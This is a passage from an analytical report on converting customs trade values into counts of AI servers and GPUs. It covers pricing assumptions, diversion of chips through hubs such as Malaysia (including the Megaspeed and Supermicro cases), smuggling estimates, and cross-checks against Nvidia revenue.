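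If an AI server costs $250,000 instead, the same trade figures give about 18,180 servers and 145,500 GPUs. The 17% lower price raises the count by 21%, or 25,000 GPUs in a single month. The customs data fit both counts equally well. If the assumed price is wrong in the same direction every month, the errors accumulate when the analyst adds up the months to estimate a stock.

The price of an ordinary server also matters, but less so as AI servers take over the trade:

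| Assumed price of an ordinary server | GPUs if imports are $6 billion | GPUs if imports are $20 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 135,600 | 515,300 |
| $8,000 | 120,500 | 504,100 |
| $12,000 | 100,000 | 488,900 |

Both columns assume 200,000 machines and $300,000 per AI server. Raising the assumed price of an ordinary server from $8,000 to $12,000 lowers the estimate by 17% in the first column and by 3% in the second. The boom has therefore made the estimate less sensitive to the ordinary server price, but a wrong AI server price still causes as large an error as before.

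The recorded quantity also contributes less than one might expect. Dividing $6 billion by $300,000 gives a ceiling of 20,000 AI servers, or 160,000 GPUs, without it. Knowing that there were 200,000 machines lowers the estimate to 120,500 GPUs. If imports were $20 billion for the same 200,000 machines, the quantity would lower the estimate by only 5%, from a ceiling of 533,300 GPUs to 504,100.

The estimate depends mostly on the price per GPU in the form in which the GPUs arrive. In the rack example, the true number is 72,000 GPUs. If an analyst wrongly assumes eight-GPU servers at $300,000, or $37,500 per GPU, the formula gives 92,900 GPUs when they arrive in racks, alongside 200,000 ordinary servers, and 78,200 when they arrive in trays. Both estimates are too high because the racks cost about $47,200 per GPU and the trays about $41,700. The 18-fold difference in the number of units between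 racks and trays has almost no effect.

### Prices by generation

Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains the research group's estimates of AI chip sales, collects reported prices for several generations of Nvidia hardware. The middle column below gives the group's own ranges for what Nvidia earns per GPU, and the right-hand column gives reported prices for whole machines.

| GPU | Nvidia's price per GPU | Price of a server or rack |
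|---|---|---|
| A100 | $10,000–15,000 (2022–23) | $199,000 for an eight-GPU DGX (2020 list price) |
| H100 and H200 | $27,000–35,000 (2023), $22,000–30,000 (2025) | H100, eight GPUs: $270,000 (2023), $190,000 for the largest buyers (2025) |
| H20, made for China | $10,000–15,000 (2024), $10,000–13,000 (2025) | Not given |
| GB200 | $33,000–42,000 | $2.6–3.5 million per 72-GPU rack |
| GB300 | $38,000–49,000 | $3.0–4.0 million per 72-GPU rack |

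The two H100 server prices come from the research firm SemiAnalysis. The lower rack prices are estimates by the bank HSBC. Apple, which is not one of the largest buyers of AI hardware, reportedly paid the top GB300 price.

Even the average price of the H100 and H200, the best documented of these products, is uncertain. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had earned $100 billion from 4 million of them outside China, or $25,000 each. Both numbers look rounded, and Epoch AI estimated an average closer to $30,000 from Nvidia's accounts.

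For imports under 8471.50, the right divisor is the price of the whole machine, because the customs value covers all its components. One estimate puts an eight-GPU H100 server at about 38% more than its GPUs alone. Dividing $1 billion of H100 servers by $34,000, the 2023 server price per GPU, gives 29,400 GPUs, while dividing by $24,000, the price of the GPU alone, gives 41,700. For boards imported as parts, the GPU-only price is more accurate, though a little low.

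The right unit price also depends on the date. The price of an H100 server fell by about 30% between 2023 and 2025, while each new generation cost more than the last. In the hypothetical month, the 2023 price of $270,000 gives 134,400 GPUs and the 2025 price of $190,000 gives 193,400, so using an old price for the same machine would miss almost a third of the GPUs. A series covering several years needs a different price for each year, weighted by the mix of generations on sale.

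The price also depends on the buyer. SemiAnalysis puts a GB200 rack at $3.2 million for the largest cloud companies and $3.5 million for smaller ones. The range for a GB300 rack is wider, from $3.0 million to $4.0 million, so $1 billion could buy racks containing between 18,000 and 24,000 GPUs. Customs statistics don't name the buyer, so this uncertainty would remain even if analysts knew the exact model.

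Accelerators from companies other than Nvidia make the conversion from dollars to machines less reliable. Google buys its TPUs from the chip designer Broadcom and doesn't sell them as Nvidia sells GPUs, so they have no comparable market price. Epoch AI estimates their price from production costs and Broadcom's profit margin. If TPU servers cost less per chip than Nvidia's, as seems likely, an analyst who applies Nvidia's prices to the whole trade flow will count too few accelerators.

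### How much of the 2026 growth was price

The GB300 ranges are based on evidence from 2025, and prices have risen since. According to Chuang (2026), in *Taiwan exports hit record high as AI servers and chip price hikes*, Taiwan's finance ministry attributed the May 2026 export record to rising electronics prices as well as AI demand. The ministry gave similar reasons for August's record, but neither Chuang nor Focus Taiwan reports how much of the growth came from price and how much from volume.

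American data can at least show how much the division matters. US imports of computers rose by 101% between the first seven months of 2025 and the same months of 2026. To find the growth in volume, divide the growth in value by the growth in price:

1 + volume growth = (1 + value growth) / (1 + price growth)

| If the average price rose by | Volume grew by |
|---|---|
| 0% | 101% |
| 10% | 83% |
| 25% | 61% |
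| 40% | 44% |

Prices would have had to double to explain all of the growth. Moving from the cheapest H100 servers, at about $24,000 per GPU, to the most expensive GB300 racks, at about $55,000, would more than double them, but much of the switch to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300, came before the comparison starts. Blackwell already made up nearly 70% of Nvidia's data-center computing revenue in the quarter that ended in April 2025. Most of the remaining change was from the GB200 to the GB300, which Epoch AI estimates costs 10% to 20% more per GPU. Higher component prices also raised the price per GPU. The table's middle rows are therefore the most plausible, and a large part of the growth was in the number of machines.

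The effect of component prices on the trade figures is hard to estimate because it also depends on Nvidia's pricing. Estimates for 2025 put high-bandwidth memory, for example, at roughly $10 to $20 per gigabyte. Each GPU in a GB300 has 288 gigabytes, so an increase of $10 per gigabyte would add $2,880 to the cost of making it. If Nvidia passed on only the extra cost, the price of the GPU would rise by about 7%. If it kept its gross margin at 75%, the price would rise by $11,520, or about 26%.

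An official price index may not help convert dollars into GPU counts, because statistical agencies try to adjust computer prices for quality. If a new GPU costs 20% more and is twice as fast, the index can fall. That is reasonable for measuring inflation or estimating total computing power, but for counting GPUs the right deflator is the plain price per GPU, including whatever buyers pay for better performance.

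### Value per kilogram

Weight offers a second check that depends less on how companies package the hardware. The prices and weights below are round-number assumptions, not measurements:

| Article | Price | Weight | Value per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary server | $8,000 | 25 kg | $320 |
| Eight-GPU server | $300,000 | 130 kg | $2,300 |
| Compute tray | $167,000 | 35 kg | $4,800 |
| Complete rack | $3.4 million | 1,400 kg | $2,400 |

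A rack costs 20 times as much as a tray but is worth only half as much per kilogram, because the frame, power equipment and cooling system are heavy and relatively cheap. All the AI hardware is worth at least seven times as much per kilogram as an ordinary server. A shipment at $2,400 per kilogram is therefore probably AI hardware, whether customs counted it as one unit or 18.

Value per kilogram could be especially useful for computer parts (8473.30), where item counts mean little. Empty chassis are bulky and cheap, while boards with data-center GPUs are worth thousands of dollars per kilogram. Gaming cards are in between.

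Weight can also help to separate price from volume. If the value of a steady flow of racks rises by 20% and its weight does not change, the racks have become more expensive, but if the weight also rises by 20%, there are probably more racks. This works only while the product stays the same, because a new model with heavier cooling would change the weight per GPU.

Weight is much less useful for choosing between two assumed prices. In the hypothetical month, 15,070 AI servers and 184,930 ordinary ones would weigh about 6.6 million kilograms. The alternative estimate of 18,180 AI servers implies a total of 6.9 million kilograms, only 5% more. Shipping weights include crates and packing materials, which could easily account for the difference.

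Mexico is the biggest gap in the weight data, because the Census Bureau publishes weights for air and sea freight but not for trucks. Value per kilogram can therefore be calculated for racks flown in from Taiwan but not for racks trucked in from Mexico. Racks from Mexico would also weigh more than their dry weight, since workers there fill the cooling manifold with coolant before shipping, according to U.S. Customs and Border Protection.

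### Testing an estimate

Analysts can best test a unit-value estimate on a flow whose contents are known. The Census Bureau breaks imports down by customs district as well as by country. If one district records 40 units from Taiwan worth $136 million, the unit value is $3.4 million, and the goods are almost certainly complete racks. An analyst can then use that price for the rest of the month's racks instead of taking one from a press report. However, the Bureau is most likely to withhold the quantity for a district with only one large importer.

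Industry forecasts provide a rough check on scale. In mid-2025, DIGITIMES projected worldwide shipments of 1.81 million AI servers that year, including more than one million high-end models with high-bandwidth memory. At the hypothetical month's rate, a year's imports would total 181,000 to 218,000 AI servers, about a fifth of the high-end total. A result of two million would have exceeded the worldwide forecast, indicating an error in the prices or the units.

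The forecast is too imprecise to resolve smaller differences, because "server" is as ambiguous in market research as it is in customs data. One million servers contain 8 million GPUs if each has eight, but 4 million if the analysts counted four-GPU trays. If every server were a complete 72-GPU rack, the total would be 72 million, which is impossible.

Dividing dollars by prices leaves a substantial error even when the data are much cleaner than customs values. Epoch AI's estimate of Blackwell GPUs, which starts from Nvidia's revenue, was about 15% below the number Nvidia announced. Nvidia's data-center revenue excludes laptops and web servers, and the company discloses a good deal about which GPU generations it sells. Customs values have neither advantage, so an estimate based on them is likely to be off by more than 15%.

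## Re-export hubs, diverted shipments and company-level records

A re-export hub imports goods on a large scale and sends many of them on to other countries. Singapore, Malaysia, Hong Kong and the United Arab Emirates are hubs for electronics. An AI server that reaches one of them may stay in a local data center, continue lawfully to a buyer elsewhere, or go to a buyer barred by export controls, which officials call diversion. Most concern about diversion involves China, because the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips there since October 2022.

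Subtracting a hub's exports from its imports shows what stayed there only if traders correctly declare everything that leaves:

| What happens to the server | Hub's import record | Hub's export record | Hub's net imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| A local data center installs it | Yes | None | Correct |
| The owner re-exports it lawfully | Yes | Yes | Correct |
| Someone exports it under a false code | Yes | Under the wrong code | Too high |
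| Someone takes it out undeclared | Yes | None | Too high |
| It passes through in transit | None | None | Correct |

A re-export hub's trade records look the same whether a server is running in a local data center or has left the country undeclared. The hub leaves goods in transit out of its trade figures, but the country that shipped them may list the hub as their destination. Taiwan could then record a server export to Malaysia that Malaysia never records as an import.

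### What the hubs publish

Singapore, Hong Kong and the United Arab Emirates publish re-exports separately from exports of their own products. Hong Kong also publishes the origin of the goods it re-exports, which most countries do not, so outsiders can see the value of Taiwanese-made computers it sent on to mainland China. Malaysia's statistics department publishes a monthly total for re-exports. Dubai reports free-zone trade separately from direct trade.

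None of these figures isolates AI servers, and all depend on honest declarations. De Soyres and colleagues found that imports under the three server codes declined in China and Hong Kong after early 2025. Hong Kong's decline could mean that fewer servers arrived or that the same number were declared under other codes.

Free-trade zones can make import figures overstate or understate the number of servers in use. If a country counts goods when they enter a zone, its import figures include servers sitting unused in a zone warehouse. If it counts them only when they clear customs, the figures could miss thousands of GPUs running in a data center inside the zone. Neither method records sales within the zone.

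Singapore's trade figures also leave out cargo that passes through on a single transport document covering the whole journey. Nvidia bills many customers in Singapore, but the hardware often goes elsewhere.

### Malaysia's imports in 2025

Malaysia drew attention in spring 2025, when recorded shipments from Taiwan reached $2.74 billion in a single month. TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) traces the figure to a post on X that cited Taiwanese government data. Ali (2025), in *Malaysia GPU imports jump 3,400 percent amid stockpiling and trans-shipment scrutiny*, gives the monthly values:

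| Period | Recorded shipments, billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| All of 2024 | 4.88 |
| January 2025 | 1.12 |
| February 2025 | 0.63 |
| March 2025 | 1.96 |
| April 2025 | 2.74 |
| January–April 2025 | 6.45 |

These figures are Taiwan's exports to Malaysia, mostly of computers rather than loose chips, although both articles call them Malaysia's GPU imports. In March, Taiwan's exports to Malaysia under heading 8471, which covers all computers, were $1.87 billion, according to Tom's Hardware. Exports of computer parts, heading 8473, were $0.06 billion, according to TrendForce. The total of $1.93 billion is almost all of the March figure in the table.

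TrendForce also gives $2.40 billion for computer exports in March, but this is probably the April figure. TrendForce compares it with $161 million a year earlier, whereas Tom's Hardware gives $402 million for March 2024.

Heading 8471 includes laptops and storage drives as well as servers, but ordinary computers can explain very little of the surge, because Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia were only $3.4 million in March 2023. AI servers are the only plausible explanation for the rest.

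### Data centers, stockpiles or onward shipment

Malaysia was building data centers quickly, so many of the servers could have been for local use. Introl's *Malaysia's $15B AI revolution powers Southeast Asia's digital future* describes a $6.5 billion investment by Oracle in a cloud region that could support up to 131,072 Blackwell GPUs. At the 2025 price of a GB200 rack, that many GPUs would cost $4.7 billion to $6.4 billion, about as much as everything Taiwan shipped in the first four months of the year. But Oracle may have ordered far fewer GPUs than the site could support.

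Data-center power capacity gives a rough check on whether all the shipments could have been installed in Malaysia. Shipments from January 2024 to April 2025 came to $11.3 billion. If they were all AI servers costing $40,000 per GPU, Malaysia received about 283,000 GPUs. At an assumed 2 kilowatts each, including cooling, these would need roughly 570 megawatts. The property consultancy Jones Lang LaSalle estimated that Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia together had nearly 2,000 megawatts of data-center capacity, according to Breached.company. The GPUs would have needed more than a quarter of that capacity, much of which was already running ordinary computers. Malaysia could therefore have installed them all only if it was filling new buildings very quickly.

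Some of the local demand came from Chinese companies. In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data to train AI models on Nvidia chips there, according to a Wall Street Journal report described by Fortune (2025). Malaysia's government said it was verifying such reports. US rules at the time generally allowed Chinese companies to rent chips outside China, and renting chips in Malaysia leaves the hardware there. Evidence that servers were ordered for a Chinese company therefore doesn't show that they went to China.

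Stockpiling ahead of the AI Diffusion Rule could explain the timing of the shipments, which climbed steeply in the two months before the rule was due to take effect on May 15, 2025. The rule would have restricted US chip exports to most countries, but the US government withdrew it just before the deadline. De Soyres and colleagues found that Taiwan's exports under the three server codes to countries other than the United States fell in the second quarter. A fall would be expected after a rush, although manufacturers may also have redirected servers to American buyers. Stockpiling would explain only when the servers arrived, and a company could later install its stockpile or sell it to someone in China.

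Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia jumped in December 2023, soon after the United States tightened its controls on China. The jump could reflect onward shipment to China, but the controls also gave Chinese companies a reason to rent computing power in Malaysia, and import data can't distinguish between the two explanations. The best evidence of diversion comes from other records, which suggest that it accounts for a substantial minority of the trade.

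The monthly figures above end in April 2025, and later evidence comes mainly from individual companies. One importer, Megaspeed, brought in $787 million of GPUs in November 2025, more than a quarter of what all buyers together imported in the record month of April. In March 2026, w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026) reported that ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, was working with Aolani Cloud on an installation of 36,000 chips. The article says these make up "500" GPUs, which only makes sense if it means 500 racks of 72 chips.

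Aolani said it was operating only about $100 million worth of hardware, 4% of the reported total, so counting the announced deal as installed stock would have overstated the stock 25-fold. Large purchases for Malaysia evidently continued into 2026, but adding up these deals does not give a national total.

### Records of individual shipments

Shipment-level records can identify the companies behind a trade flow. A bill of lading, the transport document for a cargo, usually lists the sender, the recipient, a description of the goods and their weight. A customs declaration adds a product code and a value. Commercial databases collect these records and let subscribers search them by company or product name.

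Coverage depends on national disclosure rules. The United States releases cargo lists for ships but not for aircraft or trucks, and companies can ask for their names to be withheld. Since AI servers mostly arrive by air from Taiwan and by truck from Mexico, the published lists miss most of the trade. Taiwan and Singapore do not generally release company-level records, so researchers have relied on data from countries such as Malaysia, Indonesia, Vietnam and India.

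Searches for restricted models in these databases have found small flows. All Eyes on Wagner (2025), an open-source investigation group, found six shipments of A100 and H100 GPUs to two Chinese companies, worth $642,060 in total. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that studies illicit networks, identified 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total. The average shipment was worth $268,000, roughly the price of one eight-GPU H100 server.

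C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named, and it considers its findings almost certainly an understatement. Smugglers have good reason to leave the model out of those documents, so the small total is not evidence that diversion is small.

C4ADS also searched Chinese procurement records and found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were part of much larger contracts, so a search of contract titles would have missed them.

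Financial filings can occasionally show where a single machine is. According to EconoTimes' *Gigabyte Says Blackwell Racks Were Shipped to Malaysia Under an Export License* (2026), Chinese records describe a GB300 NVL72 rack in Shanghai as security for a $14 million loan. A separate record lists a GB200 server at the same facility and names the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte. Gigabyte says it shipped racks to Malaysia under an export license. Both accounts could be true if someone else later moved the equipment to China, in which case a correctly filed Taiwanese export record would still place it in Malaysia.

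### Megaspeed

Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, is the clearest case of customs records differing from a physical count. According to Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), Bloomberg used Malaysian and Indonesian customs data to find that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, worth $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) quotes Bloomberg's account of Nvidia's inspections, which found servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs, leaving about 50,000 missing.

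The import records look plausible when checked against prices. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* that they include at least 17,544 GB300s, worth about $787 million, that arrived in November 2025. That is about $44,900 per GPU, or $3.2 million for a rack of 72, well within the known price range. A large error in the quantity would have produced an odd price, unless the value was wrong by the same factor.

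Some of the missing GPUs may have arrived after the inspections. If Nvidia's staff counted the GPUs before the November shipment, those GB300s account for about a third of the gap. But most of Megaspeed's Blackwell GPUs had arrived more than six months before Bloomberg's December 2025 report, and Nvidia's staff saw only a few thousand of them, according to Crypto News Navigator.

The inspectors' Blackwell count is hard to reconcile with their total of 86,000 GPUs. More than half of the 136,000 imported GPUs were Blackwells, which leaves fewer than 68,000 older ones. Unless Megaspeed also had GPUs that do not appear in the customs data, a true total of 86,000 must include more than 18,000 Blackwells. The inspectors' two numbers probably come from different visits or lists, so the gap of 50,000 between imports and their total is less exact than it looks.

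Nvidia denies any diversion. In mid-November 2025 it told Bloomberg that its checks had found everything where it should be. In December it said it had inspected more warehouses and found the missing hardware there, but it did not say how many chips it had found. Stanciuc writes that Nvidia told US officials it had visited eight data-center operators, two of which said they held no Megaspeed hardware.

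Nvidia also says that it banned all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025. The GB300s that arrived five months later could have come through another supplier. But in November 2025 Nvidia said it had asked the US government whether it needed to stop supplying Megaspeed and had been told no, which is harder to reconcile with a ban in June.

Megaspeed says it complies with export controls. It has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A published list of the GPUs' serial numbers and locations would be far better evidence than another total count.

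In December 2026, Reuters reported on internal Megaspeed documents that recorded $13.3 billion in contracts. According to Stanciuc (2026), *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’*, this total covers 110 contract approvals and includes deposits, amendments and overlapping deals. It therefore does not measure hardware delivered, and the documents do not show any hardware reaching China.

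Two of the entries are deposits from a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba of $2.12 billion for 615 "computing modules" and $1.52 billion for 440 Blackwell systems. Both equal about $3.45 million per unit, the price of a 72-GPU rack. If each unit is a rack, the two entries cover about 76,000 GPUs. Both entries amended an existing agreement under which the customer would use computers in data centers abroad, so they may describe some of the same machines.

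The US government put seven companies on its trade blacklist in November 2026, including Megaspeed and the Alibaba subsidiary. In the rule, it cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that diversion had occurred (Bot Mutiny, *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List*, 2026). Alibaba says its subsidiary never diverted restricted chips. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his country did not want companies to use it to get around American controls.

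Malaysia's trade ministry said it had never cleared Megaspeed and was working with customs to find out whether the company's local unit had re-exported any chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026). The ministry was still trying to find out a year after Bloomberg's findings, which suggests that it could not tell from the ordinary export records.

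The United States also announced a license requirement for advanced AI chips going to data centers in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). License applications could give officials a list of chips by buyer and site, which trade statistics don't provide, but the US government normally keeps them confidential, so outside analysts may gain little.

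### The Supermicro indictment

Prosecutors can obtain invoices, messages and surveillance video that no trade database contains. In March 2026 they charged a co-founder of the American server maker Supermicro and two other men with conspiring to smuggle Nvidia GPUs to China in servers worth about $2.5 billion, according to Fortune (2026). The charges are allegations, and prosecutors did not charge Supermicro itself, according to CRN's *Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation*.

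eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers* describes how Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States and sent them to its facilities in Taiwan, which delivered them to a Southeast Asian buyer called "Company-1" in the indictment. A logistics firm then repacked the servers and sent them to China. Before that last step, one server could have appeared in American exports, Taiwanese imports and re-exports, and a Southeast Asian country's imports. Even if each record correctly listed the server's next destination, none would have shown that it ended up in China.

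Company-1 bought servers worth $2.5 billion in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors specifically say that about $510 million worth went to China, all in a few weeks of April and May 2025. They also allege that most of Company-1's servers went there, so the true figure could be well over $1 billion.

Singh, Freifeld and Nellis report that, according to prosecutors, the conspirators prepared thousands of non-working replicas to show inspectors. A count of machines in a data center is good evidence of installed stock only if inspectors confirm the machines are real.

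Other prosecutions cover smaller quantities. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reported that Singapore charged an executive in November 2026 over purchases of 917 servers that may contain Nvidia accelerators.

### From cases to an estimate

Epoch AI used such cases to estimate how much computing power smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. Its median is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. One H100-equivalent is the 8-bit computing speed of one Nvidia H100, so a newer chip counts as more than one. The median would be roughly a third of all computing power in China. The estimate in physical chips, which is better for counting accelerators, is 466,000, with a range from 211,000 to about 1.1 million.

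The estimate combines two methods, one based on chips leaving lawful supply chains and the other on chips for sale in China. Neither method counts chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

For the supply side, Epoch AI listed alleged diversions from indictments and press investigations, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Supermicro accounts for 141,000 and Megaspeed for 111,000, together almost 90% of the total. To allow for exaggeration, Epoch AI assumed that between half and all of the $2.5 billion in Supermicro servers was diverted, and that between none and all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips went to China. It also assumed that the reporting was about 80% accurate overall.

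The last step is to scale up for undiscovered cases. Epoch AI's central assumption, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that 25% of diversion has been discovered. Its main text gives a range of 10% to 80% for this share, while a footnote gives 10% to 60%.

A simplified version of the calculation shows how much depends on this assumption. Taking the middle of the Supermicro and Megaspeed ranges, adding the other cases in full and multiplying by 80% gives about 153,000 H100-equivalents. Dividing by the detection rate gives the total:

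| Share of diversion detected | Estimated total, H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,530,000 |
| 25% | 612,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 |
| 80% | 191,000 |

Epoch AI's full simulation for this side has a median of about 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Varying the detection rate alone nearly reproduces that range. The simplified estimate also depends on how many of Megaspeed's chips went to China. At 25% detection, it falls from 612,000 to about 435,000 if none did, and rises to about 790,000 if all 50,000 did.

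For the sales side, Epoch AI multiplied the number of Chinese vendors by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, it assumed 38 to 150 vendors, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. It then scaled the result up, assuming that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers. The median estimate from this method is about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

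The combined range is narrower than either side's because Epoch AI averaged random draws from the two estimates. This method is reasonable if their errors are independent, but some cases appear in both, so the true uncertainty is probably wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Other estimates are less independent than their agreement suggests. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, and the newsletter ChinaTalk built on that work to reach a cumulative total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI also used the think tank's vendor assumptions, so an error in them would skew all three estimates in the same direction.

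Even so, some large-scale smuggling very likely took place. The indictment and the open sale of restricted chips in China are separate kinds of evidence, and both point to far more smuggling than the roughly $14 million of shipments that researchers have found in trade databases. The evidence supports a total in the hundreds of thousands of chips better than one in the tens of thousands, but it doesn't narrow the estimate further.

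### False declarations and mirror gaps

False declarations distort aggregate statistics because statisticians tabulate the code on the form and seldom see the goods. In June 2026, Malaysian customs seized 72 AI servers declared as "computer components" at Kuala Lumpur's airport, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). (The headline value is in Singapore dollars.) In October, officers at the same airport intercepted another shipment of servers, worth about US$12 million and declared as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026).

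The June servers' description, "computer components", suggests 8473.30, one of the three server codes, so the combined total for those codes would still have included them if customs had processed them as ordinary trade. The October servers' description, "electric components", suggests a code outside the three, so they would have been missing from any count of AI hardware. A false value would distort the total under either description. If the papers show the goods as in transit, Malaysia's trade figures may not include them at all.

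Since 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export or transship AI chips of American origin. The permits give officials another record to check, but anyone who expects a refusal has a reason to misdescribe the goods. Malaysian officials have not named the destination of the October shipment. They have not identified the chip manufacturer either (Popular AI, 2026, *Malaysia seized $12 million in AI servers*).

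False declarations can still show up in mirror statistics if only the exporter or only the importer lies. An exporter in Malaysia may need to hide a server from export-control officials. The Chinese importer has less reason to hide it because, according to Epoch AI, selling these chips is not illegal in China. China would then record a server import with no matching Malaysian export. If both sides use the same false description, the records match and comparing them doesn't reveal the false declaration.

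Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is far larger than freight charges or shipping delays could produce.

Lawful trade could still account for part of the $3.2 billion difference. If some servers built in Malaysia reach China through Singapore or Hong Kong, China may record Malaysia as their origin while Malaysia records the hub as their destination. The two countries may also classify the same goods under different codes, as Taiwan and the United States do with GPU boards.

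A harder problem for the smuggling explanation is that Chinese data record imports by country of origin. A Taiwanese server that passed through Malaysia should therefore appear as Taiwanese and add nothing to the gap. Smuggling can explain the gap only if Chinese importers declared Malaysia as the origin, which they might do if the shipping papers listed it. Chinese customs declarations could show whether they did, but they are not public.

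At $25,000 to $50,000 per GPU, $3.2 billion would buy 64,000 to 128,000 GPUs, or 14% to 27% of Epoch AI's median estimate of 466,000 smuggled chips. If that estimate is about right, most smuggled chips entered China by other routes or under declarations that left no gap between the two countries' records, even if the whole $3.2 billion gap consisted of smuggled servers.

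## Checking trade flows against vendor revenue

Customs records can miss a diverted or misdeclared server, but the company that sold its chips still books the revenue. Analysts can therefore use vendors' accounts to check trade data without relying on honest declarations. The comparison requires adjustments because accounts and customs data record the same chip at different prices and often under different countries.

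### Counting chips from revenue

To estimate how many GPUs Nvidia has sold, Epoch AI starts with the company's compute revenue, which covers GPUs and servers but not networking equipment. It splits each quarter's revenue among GPU models, mostly using what Nvidia tells investors, and then divides each model's revenue by an estimated price.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that through October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs (the H100 and H200) and 3 million Blackwells, not counting China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Its Hopper figure is about 8% above Huang's and its Blackwell figure 15% below, but its total of 6.84 million is only 2% below his 7 million. The model may assign too much revenue to Hopper, or its Blackwell prices may be too high.

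This is a good result, but the revenue and unit counts both come from Nvidia. The method also works less well for companies that design chips for their own data centers. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025), an earlier version of the same work, estimated that Amazon had deployed about 2.5 million Trainium2 accelerators by the end of 2025. In February 2026, Amazon put the number at 1.4 million.

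Trade data can add an independent source and some evidence of where the machines went. They also cover hardware from every designer, including those that publish no sales figures. Trade data may become more useful as Nvidia's accounts change. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Earnings Spotlight* (2026) reports that Nvidia reorganized its revenue reporting in May 2026 and set a target of $20 billion in CPU sales for the year. As Nvidia sells more CPUs, its revenue becomes a less reliable indicator of GPU sales.

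### The price at each border

Epoch AI illustrates the supply chain with round numbers. Nvidia pays its manufacturers $10,000 to make a chip and sells it to a server maker for $40,000. The server maker puts it in a server and charges the data center's owner $50,000 per chip. The price on a customs declaration depends on which of these sales the border crossing belongs to:

| Movement | Likely value per chip | Customs record |
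|---|---|---|
| A factory in Taiwan buys the GPU there | $40,000 | None |
| A factory in Mexico imports the loose GPU | $40,000 | Taiwanese export, Mexican import |
| Nvidia brings the GPU into the United States before selling it | Possibly $10,000 | US import |
| The finished server enters the United States | $50,000 | US import |

A compute tray shipped from Taiwan to Mexico would be worth between $40,000 and $50,000 per chip. Epoch AI mentions the $10,000 case only as a possibility, but if it were common, American import figures would greatly understate the number of chips arriving.

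US imports should therefore exceed Nvidia's chip revenue for the same machines. If 100,000 GPUs arrive in finished servers, Nvidia books $4 billion and the United States records imports of $5 billion. Imports of only $4 billion would leave a fifth of the servers unaccounted for.

### Billing addresses

Nvidia's revenue by country cannot replace customs data on destinations. Nvidia sells many of its chips to foreign server makers, and it sorts its revenue by where the customer has its headquarters. If Foxconn, a Taiwanese company, buys GPUs for a factory in Mexico that builds servers for a data center in Texas, Nvidia reports the revenue under Taiwan. Taiwan's customs service records an export to Mexico, and American customs records an import from Mexico. If Dell, a Texas company, buys the same GPUs for a customer in Malaysia, Nvidia reports American revenue for machines that may never enter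 the United States.

Nvidia's "Taiwan" revenue and Taiwan's exports measure different things, as do Nvidia's "United States" revenue and American imports. To compare revenue with trade flows, an analyst has to start from Nvidia's worldwide revenue and estimate how much of the hardware went to the United States.

### From Nvidia's revenue to expected imports

The following calculation uses vendor revenue to estimate how much AI hardware the United States should have imported in 2025. It assumes that a server reaches the United States about two months after Nvidia sells the chips, so 2025 imports correspond to sales from November 2024 to October 2025.

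Epoch AI lists Nvidia's compute revenue as $111.0 billion for the last nine months of the 12-month period. Data center revenue for the first three months was about $35.6 billion, as implied by a UBS forecast that it would grow 18% to $42 billion in the next quarter. Compute made up about 89% of Nvidia's data center revenue that fiscal year, which puts compute revenue at about $32 billion for the first three months and $143 billion for the whole period.

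| Billions of dollars, running total | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's compute revenue | 143 | 143 | 143 |
| Remove software and cloud services (5%, 3%, 1%) | 136 | 139 | 142 |
| Keep only hardware for the United States (50%, 65%, 79%) | 68 | 90 | 112 |
| Add server makers' parts and margin (15%, 25%, 38%) | 78 | 113 | 154 |
| Remove assembly done in the United States (20%, 10%, none) | 76 | 110 | 154 |
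| Add AMD's accelerators | 79 | 116 | 162 |
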